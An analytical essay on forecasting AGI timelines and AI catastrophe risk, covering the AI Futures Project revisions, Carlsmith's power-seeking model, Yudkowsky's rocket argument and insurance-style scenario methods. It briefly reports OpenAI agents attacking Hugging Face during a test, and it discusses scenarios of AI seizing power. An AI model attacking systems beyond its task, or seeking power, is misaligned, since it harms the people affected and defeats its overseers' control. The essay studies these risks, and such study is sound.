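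Cotra had based her expectation for the tests on how quickly AI systems improved on the previous generation of tests. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, came out in January 2021. AI systems were halfway to a perfect score in a year and a half, and she thought they took about another year to finish. Around the time of the debate, she was arranging funding for tests of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. A little over a year later, agents seemed able to do several-hour programming tasks. Another commenter objected that models still failed nearly all the tasks in one cybersecurity set that had taken the fastest human teams more than 40 minutes.

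Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in July 2025. Anthropic alone was already earning at more than twice the rate Erdil had expected for 2033, based on the run rate Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). Early in 2025 Erdil had cut his median estimate of the time until remote jobs are automated from 40 years to 30. He didn't cut it further because progress in other abilities, such as staying coherent over long tasks, had been roughly what he expected.

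Kokotajlo also wrote a dated scenario and asked how each stage would change the others' minds. He later stressed that it was a thought experiment, about a year faster than his median. These are their chances of AGI by 2027 if the scenario had come true up to each stage:

| Stage and its date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Better model that can use a screen (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
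| 2. Popular general-purpose agent (mid-2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Larger model and better agent (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat it as a coworker, and AI researchers' productivity doubles (mid-2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all AI research by itself (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The last stage was superintelligent AGI in the third quarter of 2026, which did not happen. Looking back, Kokotajlo thought events had reached about stage 4, a few months late. The stages are vague, as the others complained at the time, so he may be judging his own scenario generously.

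Erdil's numbers show roughly where he expected the missing obstacle to be. His estimate would have stayed at 30% even with millions of people using an AI coworker, then jumped to 95% once AI was doing the research alone. He added that it would be far below 95% if AI could automate research but not the other work of running an AI company. A forecaster who can't name an obstacle can therefore still estimate roughly at what stage of AI progress it would appear, and watch for that stage.

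### Errors by type of forecast

There is fairly good evidence that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do. Cotra, Erdil and the participants in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute all expected slower progress on tests than occurred. In that tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. The evidence is weaker that forecasters also predict too early a date for AGI and for its widespread use.

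These errors are not independent, since one development can make progress faster than many forecasters expected. One commenter moved towards Kokotajlo's view after the debate, citing mainly faster progress on tests, along with the success of o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Kokotajlo was also surprised by a blocker in the same period, when companies apparently ran short of training text about one generation of models earlier than he had expected. Benchmark scores still rose faster than he had forecast, so on that measure the accelerant outweighed the blocker.

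Forecasts of capability also include a counterexample, the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that progress had gone at roughly 70 to 90% of the predicted speed. The scenario also wrongly predicted that AI would matter much more to the public by then and that China would have merged its leading AI projects.

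The apparent bias towards early dates in AGI forecasts could come entirely from which forecasts can be checked. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrongly predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. Cotra says that some employees of AI companies predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025, which also looks too early. But a forecast of 2050 cannot be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. Until then, every failed forecast must have been too early, even if most forecasts are too late.

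Cotra thought that Moravec looked "super good" because he had realised early that computing power would matter. Erdil was less impressed. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would take 22 years. If it arrives at Cotra's median of about 2037, it will have taken 49, more than twice as long. It is too early to judge Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of 2029 or Shane Legg's forecast, made in about 2001, of an even chance by 2028.

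Revisions to forecasts provide some evidence before the outcome is known, and they have mostly been toward earlier dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. The passage of time explains only 5 of those 45 years. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. These revisions suggest the earlier forecasts were too late, but they can't show that the new ones are right.

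Surveys of researchers are harder to interpret. In 2023 AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. The 69-year gap is strange, since a machine that is better at every task should be able to do any job. The answers also depended on whether the survey gave a year and asked for the probability, or gave a probability and asked for the year. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, noise this large would make it hard to establish whether the researchers' forecasts erred toward early or late dates.

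Forecasts of AI adoption have erred in both directions. In 2023 Cotra said that AI products had only just reached the level she had imagined for 2021, and in 2025 she said that she had again overestimated how much non-programmers would use AI. But revenue grew much faster than Erdil expected. Anyone correcting a forecast of "adoption" therefore has to specify whether the word means money spent or everyday use.

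### A line in the model for unnamed gaps

At least one published model of AI progress explicitly allows for unknown unknowns. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods started from an AI that had mastered a particular set of research tasks, then added the time needed to close each remaining gap, such as handling very large programs and working without outside feedback. The last entry in the table of gaps was "Other task difficulty gaps", with the description "Accounting for unknown unknowns".

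| Forecaster | Median for unnamed gaps | 80% range | Share of all gaps, adding up the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 3 months | 0.5 to 18 months | 9% |
| Eli Lifland | 5.5 months | 1 to 30 months | 13% |
| Two forecasters from the firm FutureSearch | 14.7 months | 2 to 58.8 months | 20% |

The months measure progress at the 2024 rate, so the same progress would take less calendar time if AI sped up research. The shares in the last column are calculated from the published medians. The two outside forecasters allowed almost three times as long for the unnamed gaps as Lifland did.

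Lifland's allowance has a lognormal distribution, and a range of 1 to 30 months implies a mean of about 13 months, more than twice his median. The allowance also can't be negative. Each gap in the model starts where the last one ends, so the allowance can represent an obstacle that nobody thought of but not a discovery that closes three gaps at once. It can only lengthen the forecast, and this follows from the structure of the model rather than from evidence about AI.

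*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that forecasts based on listing the gaps AI must close have a poor record, because people are bad at judging which abilities a task needs. Once AI systems close the listed gaps, people discover more. For example, some people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. One reply is that the warning is fair, but that with earlier tests it was usually clearer that passing them would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding. That may be right, but it would also seem right to someone who had missed a gap.

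The forecasters made a second allowance outside the model, which also moved their forecasts later. Lifland moved from 2028 to 2030, Jurkovic from 2027 to 2028, and FutureSearch from 2032 to 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a response from FutureSearch, argues that it is hard to consider every factor when working within a model, and notes that both groups gave significant weight to some other factor greatly slowing things down. Applying both allowances could count the same unnamed gaps twice.

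Lifland adjusted his model's forecasts in both directions. In December 2025 the model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. This correction was smaller than his previous one because the new model was better tested. He also raised the chance of superintelligence arriving within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%. He still thought that unknown mistakes in that part of the model pointed towards slower progress, but he thought that factors he knew the model left out, such as AI speeding up the design and production of chips, mattered more.

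### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough to show a pattern.

| Date | Reason for the revision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lifland corrects both *AI 2027* models after feedback | His model medians move 2 years later |
| December 2025 | A new model replaces them | Full coding automation moves 3 to 5 years later |
| April 2026 | Three months of new evidence | Kokotajlo's Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
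| August 2026 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | An estimate of how far AI is speeding up AI research | AI likely to replace all human AI researchers in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later when the group repaired its models, then earlier in response to new evidence about AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opens with a reminder that the group had promised revisions in both directions. If the symmetry argument is right, forecasters who have already allowed for the biases they know about should revise in both directions, but five revisions are too few to test this.

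The repairs all moved the dates later because the worst omissions were constraints. Besides assuming that software research never gets harder, the *AI 2027* model left out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Including it delays the forecast by about a year. Until August 2026 the newer model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI with improved methods. Including that time makes very rapid progress after the Automated Coder less likely. If correcting an omission were equally likely to move a forecast earlier or later, all three corrections would move it later one time in eight. This is weak evidence of a direction, but it comes from this group's own models, which are the most relevant reference class here.

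In the August update, Halstead similarly thought that real research has more sequential steps than any neat mathematical model includes. So in a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The update gives the retraining time as an example and adds that there may be similar things the group hasn't thought of.

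Less than three months later, the forecasts moved sharply earlier. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies on a multiplicative scale, AI alone multiplied the rate of progress by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, with a range from 1.2 to 2.4.

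The group calculated that METR's central estimate put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had seemed too fast in August. All the forecasters now thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusion. The range of METR's estimate is wide, which leaves a good deal of doubt.

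The acceleration was not an unknown unknown, because AI speeding up AI research had been central to every version of the authors' model. They called it very unexpected because of its size. Kokotajlo had already given the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, so 2027 was well within the range he had considered. The largest revision of 2026 therefore came from a factor that already had a parameter and an error bar. This is little evidence of whether Halstead was right to expect unlisted factors to cause delay, though it shows that a listed factor can easily outweigh them.

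### Broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people should stop debating whether AGI is near or far and that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. He uses "transformative" to mean powerful enough to take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's, and able to double the rate of scientific and technological progress.

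He gives two reasons. The first is that well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow range must believe she sees things more clearly than most of them. The second is that the experts' own distributions are wide. For AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's median was then 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. His most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

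Ord suggests that mixing the views of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable approach. Averaging their opening answers about AGI by 2027 gives (50% + 20% + 6%) / 3, or about 25%. Mixing forecasts protects against factors that only some of the experts missed, but less so against factors that all of them missed. Cotra's and Erdil's medians were 27 years apart, yet both had expected slower progress on tests.

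Planning around a wide distribution also leads to different choices than planning around its median. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect, and gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If a book is worthless once such AI exists, this risk lowers its expected value by only a fifth. Ord therefore defends slow projects such as founding research fields, while also urging governments to prepare for an early arrival.

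One critic accepted the wide distribution but still thought most people should work on the early scenarios. A person's work may make more difference if there is little time and few others are prepared, so the choice of what to work on doesn't depend only on how likely each scenario is. Ord similarly says that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later.

In his essay, Ord treats several events as rough signs of the same threshold, including AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and a doubling of technological progress. Another reader thought these could happen years apart and would need separate forecasts. Someone replied that if AI could do half of all people's work, it would also be doing AI research so fast that the other changes would soon follow. The appropriate width of the distribution therefore depends partly on whether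 these events would happen close together.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's dates assume the fastest feasible progress, so a reader who treats them as predictions of what will happen is likely to expect advanced AI too early. The group settled on this assumption only in August 2026. Before that, its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some authors assumed there would be none. The group chose the assumption because it thought this was more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

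The direction of the omission follows from the definition here because, if the technical forecast is right, a deliberate slowdown can only delay the actual date. Suppose Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 is right under the group's condition. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the 60% to 20%. The overall chance of an Automated Coder by then is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

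Such delays soon occurred. Two days after the August update, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Its AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that the company had paused training again after further incidents with its agents.

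Few people could have described these incidents in 2023, but a pause was not an unknown unknown, since Habryka had asked all three forecasters whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing down. Kokotajlo assumed that this would cause a delay of no more than a year. Cotra included it in a long tail of reasons for delay, and expected the growing number of people with a stake in AI to slow progress more than any concerted effort would. Erdil gave less weight to particular causes like this than to the general chance that he was missing something.

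A two-week pause hardly matters to a forecast whose 80% interval covers decades. Longer pauses would matter more, and they are probably most likely when AI is advancing quickly, because the serious incidents that would prompt them require capable agents. If so, pauses would remove more probability from the very early dates than from the late ones. Adding the same delay to every date would miss this effect.

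The condition also makes the forecasts harder to test. If the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by 2030, the forecasters could say they were right about the technology and that pauses caused the delay. A commenter on the 2023 debate raised this problem, and Kokotajlo proposed a check. If the largest training run in 2030 uses about as much computing power as the largest in 2023, governments must have intervened. If it uses thousands of times more, on the same type of AI or something stronger, and AGI still hasn't arrived, he will say he was wrong. This check would identify a long halt, but a series of short pauses could delay AGI while the largest training runs kept growing.

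## Unknown unknowns in forecasts of AI catastrophe

Unlike people who forecast when AI milestones will arrive, people who forecast an AI catastrophe will mostly never learn how wrong they were. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, a forecaster who put the risk at 10% may still have been right. With so little to check against, people disagree about how unknown unknowns affect such an estimate. Some think they make it worthless, some see them as a reason for calm, some see them as a reason for alarm, and others think the effect depends on how the forecaster sets out the problem.

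### Whether any number is usable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept forecasting of AI catastrophe as an academic activity but think governments should ignore the results. A government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify it to them, so a forecaster needs some way to convince a sceptic. They consider three, which correspond closely to Knight's three kinds of probability:

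- Induction means counting similar cases. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these tells us whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- Deduction means calculating from a model. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physics gives a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
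- Subjective estimation means trusting a forecaster's judgment, usually because of her track record. Without cases or a theory behind it, they say, the number is a guess.

Their main evidence that the guesses are poor comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

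| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and the organisers offered money for success. Few changed their minds, and the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. So the participants had no shared evidence strong enough to settle the question, although the right answer could still lie within their range.

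If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters, because specialists have often forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. The tournament's results are a small reason to doubt this, since the superforecasters underestimated the chance that AI would win Olympiad gold even more than the specialists did. But skill at predicting what AI will be able to do may not carry over to predicting whether it will kill people.

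Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that you can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

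Their conclusion that nobody can detect such exaggeration from the record is too strong. Their forecasters answer questions of every kind, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a true chance below 1%. Someone testing for exaggeration would ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and her numbers were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. The harder problem is that a forecaster who exaggerates the risk of floods and coups may not judge AI the same way.

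They give several reasons why estimates may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range.

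The last reason doesn't show a bias. As they acknowledge in a footnote to their essay, the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. By the law of iterated expectations, her probability for the event is the mean, 0.37%, even though that is well above the middle value.

They argue that unknown unknowns make the problem worse. They agree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a forecaster must allow for errors in her own analysis. But she can't use a model to estimate the chance that the model is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. The flawed-argument formula also leaves these two inputs to judgment, so a forecaster who allows for such errors ends up with a guess even if she started with a model.

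A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about the risk. They also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

Any decision does imply something about the probability, even if the government never states one. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. With p as the chance of a catastrophe without the measure, it is worth its cost if:

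p × 10% × $100 trillion > cost

| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01% |
| $100 billion | 1% |
| $1 trillion | 10% |

Both of the tournament's medians would justify the cheapest measure, and neither would justify the most expensive. A government would have to decide which group to believe only for the $100 billion measure. The objection to using numbers is therefore strongest for costly policies, such as halting AI development, and fairly weak for cheap ones.

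In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor kept their earlier view of the estimates and recommended resilience, meaning preparations that limit harm across many possible futures. Preparing this way reduces the need for a probability of catastrophe, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on the preparations.

### Going ahead under radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, also rejects numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe. He argues that nobody can predict the longer-term results of AI, just as nobody had much idea what would follow when the printing press and fossil fuels first came into use. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as quite unlikely. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI.

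Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board an aeroplane if it were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Americans have lived through decades of relative safety and slow technological change, and he thinks that period is ending whatever they do about AI. In his view, the future will be dangerous either way, and the choice is whether to have the benefits of AI, which include help with other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. He also supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

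Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect. He then considers three better arguments that Cowen might have had in mind.

One argument is that inventions have rarely threatened humanity, so the risk is low until someone proves otherwise. Alexander replies that the estimate depends on which record people choose. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times, from *Australopithecus* onwards, a more intelligent species has replaced the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%. Neither record gives a usable number. The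 first has the survival problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument, and the second is weak because a species that gradually evolved into the next one was not killed by it.

Alexander objects to another possible argument, that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred scenarios. He says that the scenarios aren't equally likely or equally specific, and that anyone could lower the estimate just by thinking up more harmless ones. Also, even if each of the hundred scenarios had a 1% chance, the risk of extinction would be 30% if thirty of them ended in it.

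The last is that people may treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the Covid-19 pandemic, who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people before anyone had studied the question.

Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance, and needs a specific argument for any other number. But this is the principle of indifference again, and someone who divided the future into extinction, dictatorship and prosperity could use it to reach 33% without a specific argument.

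The charge is fair against Cowen's remarks about distant possibilities but doesn't apply to his answer to the aeroplane objection, where he compares two risky options without claiming that either is safe. However, if nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of AI, Cowen can't foresee that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, as he says he expects, or that AI will prolong American leadership. He also can't use radical agnosticism to rule out that a slower approach would keep many of the benefits. He might be able to use the record of fire and printing, if it shows that surprises from new technology have mostly been good. His argument would then rest on that record, just as the argument for precaution rests on a record of bad surprises.

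Cowen gives one reason to think that the omissions have a direction. He says that the longer people argue about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become. It is easier to describe destruction than to imagine how a changed society would hold together. If he is right, people who list scenarios will find most of the disasters and miss many of the good outcomes, so a forecaster who estimates the risk by counting her scenarios should lower her estimate. This is plausible, but it applies only to estimates made in that way, and people who hope to profit from AI may have the opposite bias.

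Cowen and his critics also disagree about who has the burden of proof. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argues that the worriers need to be more convincing and are too willing to give the state power over a risk that is far from certain. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that anyone who wants to restrict AI must justify the risk estimate behind the restrictions, so their essay leaves out reasons the risk might be underestimated. This burden of proof may be a good rule for a free society, but it doesn't make catastrophe less likely.

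### The rocket argument

Yudkowsky thinks surprises will mostly make things worse. In 2023 he argued that when people are wrong about a hard engineering problem, the mistake rarely makes the problem easier. In his example, engineers who misunderstand something when they build their first rocket should expect it to explode, rather than fly further on less fuel and land where they wanted.

Very few arrangements of fuel, metal and valves will reach orbit, and a design that is meant to work is already close to one of them, so almost any unplanned change moves it away. Yudkowsky thinks that similarly few designs for superintelligent AI are safe, and that an unknown flaw in a plan for building a safe one is therefore much more likely to ruin the plan than to improve it.

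A commenter on Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) expected many of his own ideas about how AI will develop to be wrong, and this made him more pessimistic. He argued that if people can't predict basic things, such as when an AI system will understand its own situation, they will find it hard to make the system safe.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 that machine learning tolerates changes that would destroy a rocket. Engineers can often delete some of a trained neural network's connections, or double the size of the network before training it, and it still works. If AI tolerates change this well, an unforeseen change needn't lead to disaster.

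Pope's point weakens the comparison but doesn't settle the question. A network that still writes good code after losing some connections has kept its abilities, but this doesn't show that its aims would hold up as well under unexpected conditions, and the safety of a very capable system depends on its aims. Rocket engineers eventually built reliable rockets by learning from many early failures, so Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on the claim that people won't get repeated attempts with superintelligent AI.

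The argument also depends on which belief turns out to be wrong. An engineer who is wrong about why her rocket will work is likely to lose it, but if a critic is wrong about why it won't work, the rocket will fly. In 1920 a *New York Times* editorial mocked the physicist Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum, a mistake that made spaceflight look harder than it was. Solar power, another hard engineering problem, also turned out easier than the modellers thought. So the rocket argument gives a good reason to be less confident in a plan for safe AI, but it doesn't give the same reason to raise a forecast that already assumes every such plan will fail.

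The numbers show why. Suppose that two forecasters each think there is a 30% chance that something unlisted matters, so w is 30%. One has a model that puts the risk of catastrophe at 90%, and the other has a model that puts it at 5%. Their adjusted forecasts depend on q, the risk if something unlisted does matter:

| q | Adjusted from 90% | Adjusted from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 78% | 18.5% |
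| 80% | 87% | 27.5% |

All three values of q lower the first forecast and raise the second. If the two forecasters agree about q, allowing for unknown unknowns brings their forecasts closer together. Another commenter on Ngo's post argued, for the pessimists, that doubt about a model brings little comfort to someone who wasn't reassured before she built it. With a q of 80%, the adjustment lowers the 90% forecast by only 3 percentage points.

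### What has to go right

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. The steps concern AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
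| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% in 2022. Small changes to the probabilities can produce an increase of that size, since raising both 40% figures to 56% gives 10%.

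Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that disaster is the default and that survival needs many things to go right. In his view, researchers have to solve the technical problem, the organisation that builds the AI has to use the solution, and the rest of the world has to leave it enough time and freedom to do so. He therefore objected to presenting catastrophe as the outcome that needs a series of events.

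Adding an overlooked requirement lowers the estimated risk if the forecast lists what catastrophe requires, but raises it if the forecast lists what survival requires. If Carlsmith missed a step required for catastrophe, and that step has an 80% chance, his estimate falls from 5.1% to 4.1%. Suppose instead that survival requires six things, each with an 80% chance given the others. The chance of survival is then 26%, so the risk is 74%. Two more such requirements would raise the risk to 83%.

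Carlsmith's six steps are close to being required for the catastrophe he describes, in which AI systems take power for themselves, so a forgotten step should lower his estimate. But AI could contribute to a catastrophe without those steps, for example if a person used an obedient system to make a weapon. Other routes, if forgotten, should raise any estimate of the total risk that uses his 5% as the whole answer.

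Soares's requirements pass the test only if AI is dangerous by default. If ordinary methods produce AI that does what people want, humanity can survive without a special technical solution or a careful organisation. Carlsmith's third step covers almost exactly this question, and he gives that step a 40% probability. The choice between the two presentations therefore depends on a known unknown that both men have thought about at length. A forecaster has to answer this question before she can work out the direction of omissions, so she can't use that direction to answer it.

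### Expecting to worry more later

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith discusses people who treat the risk as remote now but would be frightened if they saw very capable AI. He reacted somewhat like this himself, becoming more worried once systems like GPT-4 existed even though he had expected them in the abstract. He argues that a development people expect shouldn't change their estimate of the risk much when it arrives, and that someone who can foresee their later alarm should feel some of it already.

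The law of iterated expectations limits how likely a forecaster can consider a large rise in her own estimate. Suppose she puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% but would put it at 20% if AI began to do most scientific research by itself. Her 1% must be at least 20% times the probability she gives to that development, so that probability can be at most 5%. If she thinks the development has a 50% chance of happening, her estimate today should be at least 10%.

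This lets a forecaster use her own reactions to developments she can describe, even if she can't say what would go wrong afterwards. It doesn't favour pessimism in general. A forecaster who puts the chance of doom at 90%, and expects to lower it to 30% if the next few generations of AI behave well, can give that good behaviour at most about a 14% chance. If she gave it a higher chance, the average of her expected later estimates would be below 90%, even if she became certain of doom in every other case. The argument also assumes that her later reaction will be reasonable.

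### Arguing across different levels of doubt

Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky at length, thinks many arguments about AI risk fail because the two sides follow different norms for reporting their beliefs. People following what he calls inside view norms state what their model implies, while people following Knightian norms first adjust for possible gaps in the model. Someone following Knightian norms who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still give cooperation a 10% or 30% chance, because she doubts that her imagination is a good guide.

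In his example of how this goes wrong, one person says the risk from AI is 90%, and another asks how anyone could be so sure about something unprecedented. The first answers that she has thought about it a lot and sees hardly any way to survive. The second says nobody can forecast that well. Both become frustrated, and they never discuss why she sees so few ways to survive.

Ngo has three pieces of advice for her:

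- Describe the model where possible, for instance by saying "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive" rather than "we're all going to die".
- When making a claim about the world, choose words that would stay true with more or less doubt, such as "we're probably all going to die".
- When giving a number, say that it leaves out the adjustment that other people would make.

Ngo doesn't think the adjustment has to be arbitrary. A forecaster can't calculate it from the content of her model, but she can consider how long she has worked on the subject and how many of her predictions have come true. He also thinks some gaps come from asking the wrong question. For example, someone in the early nineteenth century who tried to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have considered every science she knew without thinking of computer science.

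Ngo would ideally split a forecast into the chance that a claim is true, the chance that it is false, and the part covered by Knightian uncertainty. If the 90% model has a 30% chance that something unlisted matters, the split is 63% for catastrophe, 7% for survival and 30% for the unknown. He notices that people usually choose the claim that they think has the burden of proof and add the unknown part to "false". Someone who wants the worriers to prove their case will therefore report a risk of 63%, while someone who wants AI companies to prove that their systems are safe will report 93%. The first has set q to 0% and the second to 100%, without learning anything about the unknown part.

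A commenter doubted that better wording would help with someone like Cowen, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about how to reason, not only about how to report the answer. Ngo accepted that the philosophical disagreement is real but thought it would matter less once people discussed the details of AI. He also said that possibilities nobody can conceive of rarely affect what anyone should do. That may be true when people choose between technical plans, but it is less convincing for a government deciding how much to spend on general emergency planning, which is most useful against dangers the government hasn't listed.

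Another commenter suggested that forecasters name the conditions under which their models would fail. For example, a forecaster who models how quickly AI can improve itself can say what she would see if each part of the model were wrong. Someone replied that the deeper worry is that "improving itself" may not be a useful idea. Naming the conditions would still help in that case, because she would notice the model failing, though perhaps too late to act.

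### Turning unimagined harms into estimates

Insurers already price disasters that have never happened. For its terrorism insurance programme, the US Treasury asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The imaginary bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and scattered radioactive caesium, which the wind carried about 10 kilometres north-east.

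Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing the same regularly for advanced AI. They sort harmful events into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". An analyst who uses only observed events treats the other two groups as if they didn't exist. Telling detailed stories moves events out of the last group, and the procedure repeats the following steps:

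1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes one detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of experienced underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines both sets of estimates into one figure for the risk.
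5. It publishes the story and the revised estimates.
6. It writes a new story and starts again.

In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent from cheap ingredients. He makes five vials in a laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway carriages, which 5,000 people use before the subway shuts down. Because the story describes each stage, it shows where someone could intervene. A company could watch for suspicious requests to its AI, and the police could check which laboratories hold the ingredients.

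The combined figure is an expected loss, found by multiplying each event's yearly frequency by its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that known kinds of AI accident cost $50 million a year on average. The agency adds two stories:

| Event | Chance per year | Cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known accidents | | | $50 million |
| First story | 1 in 1,000 | $20 billion | $20 million |
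| Second story | 1 in 10,000 | $500 billion | $50 million |
| Total | | | $120 million |

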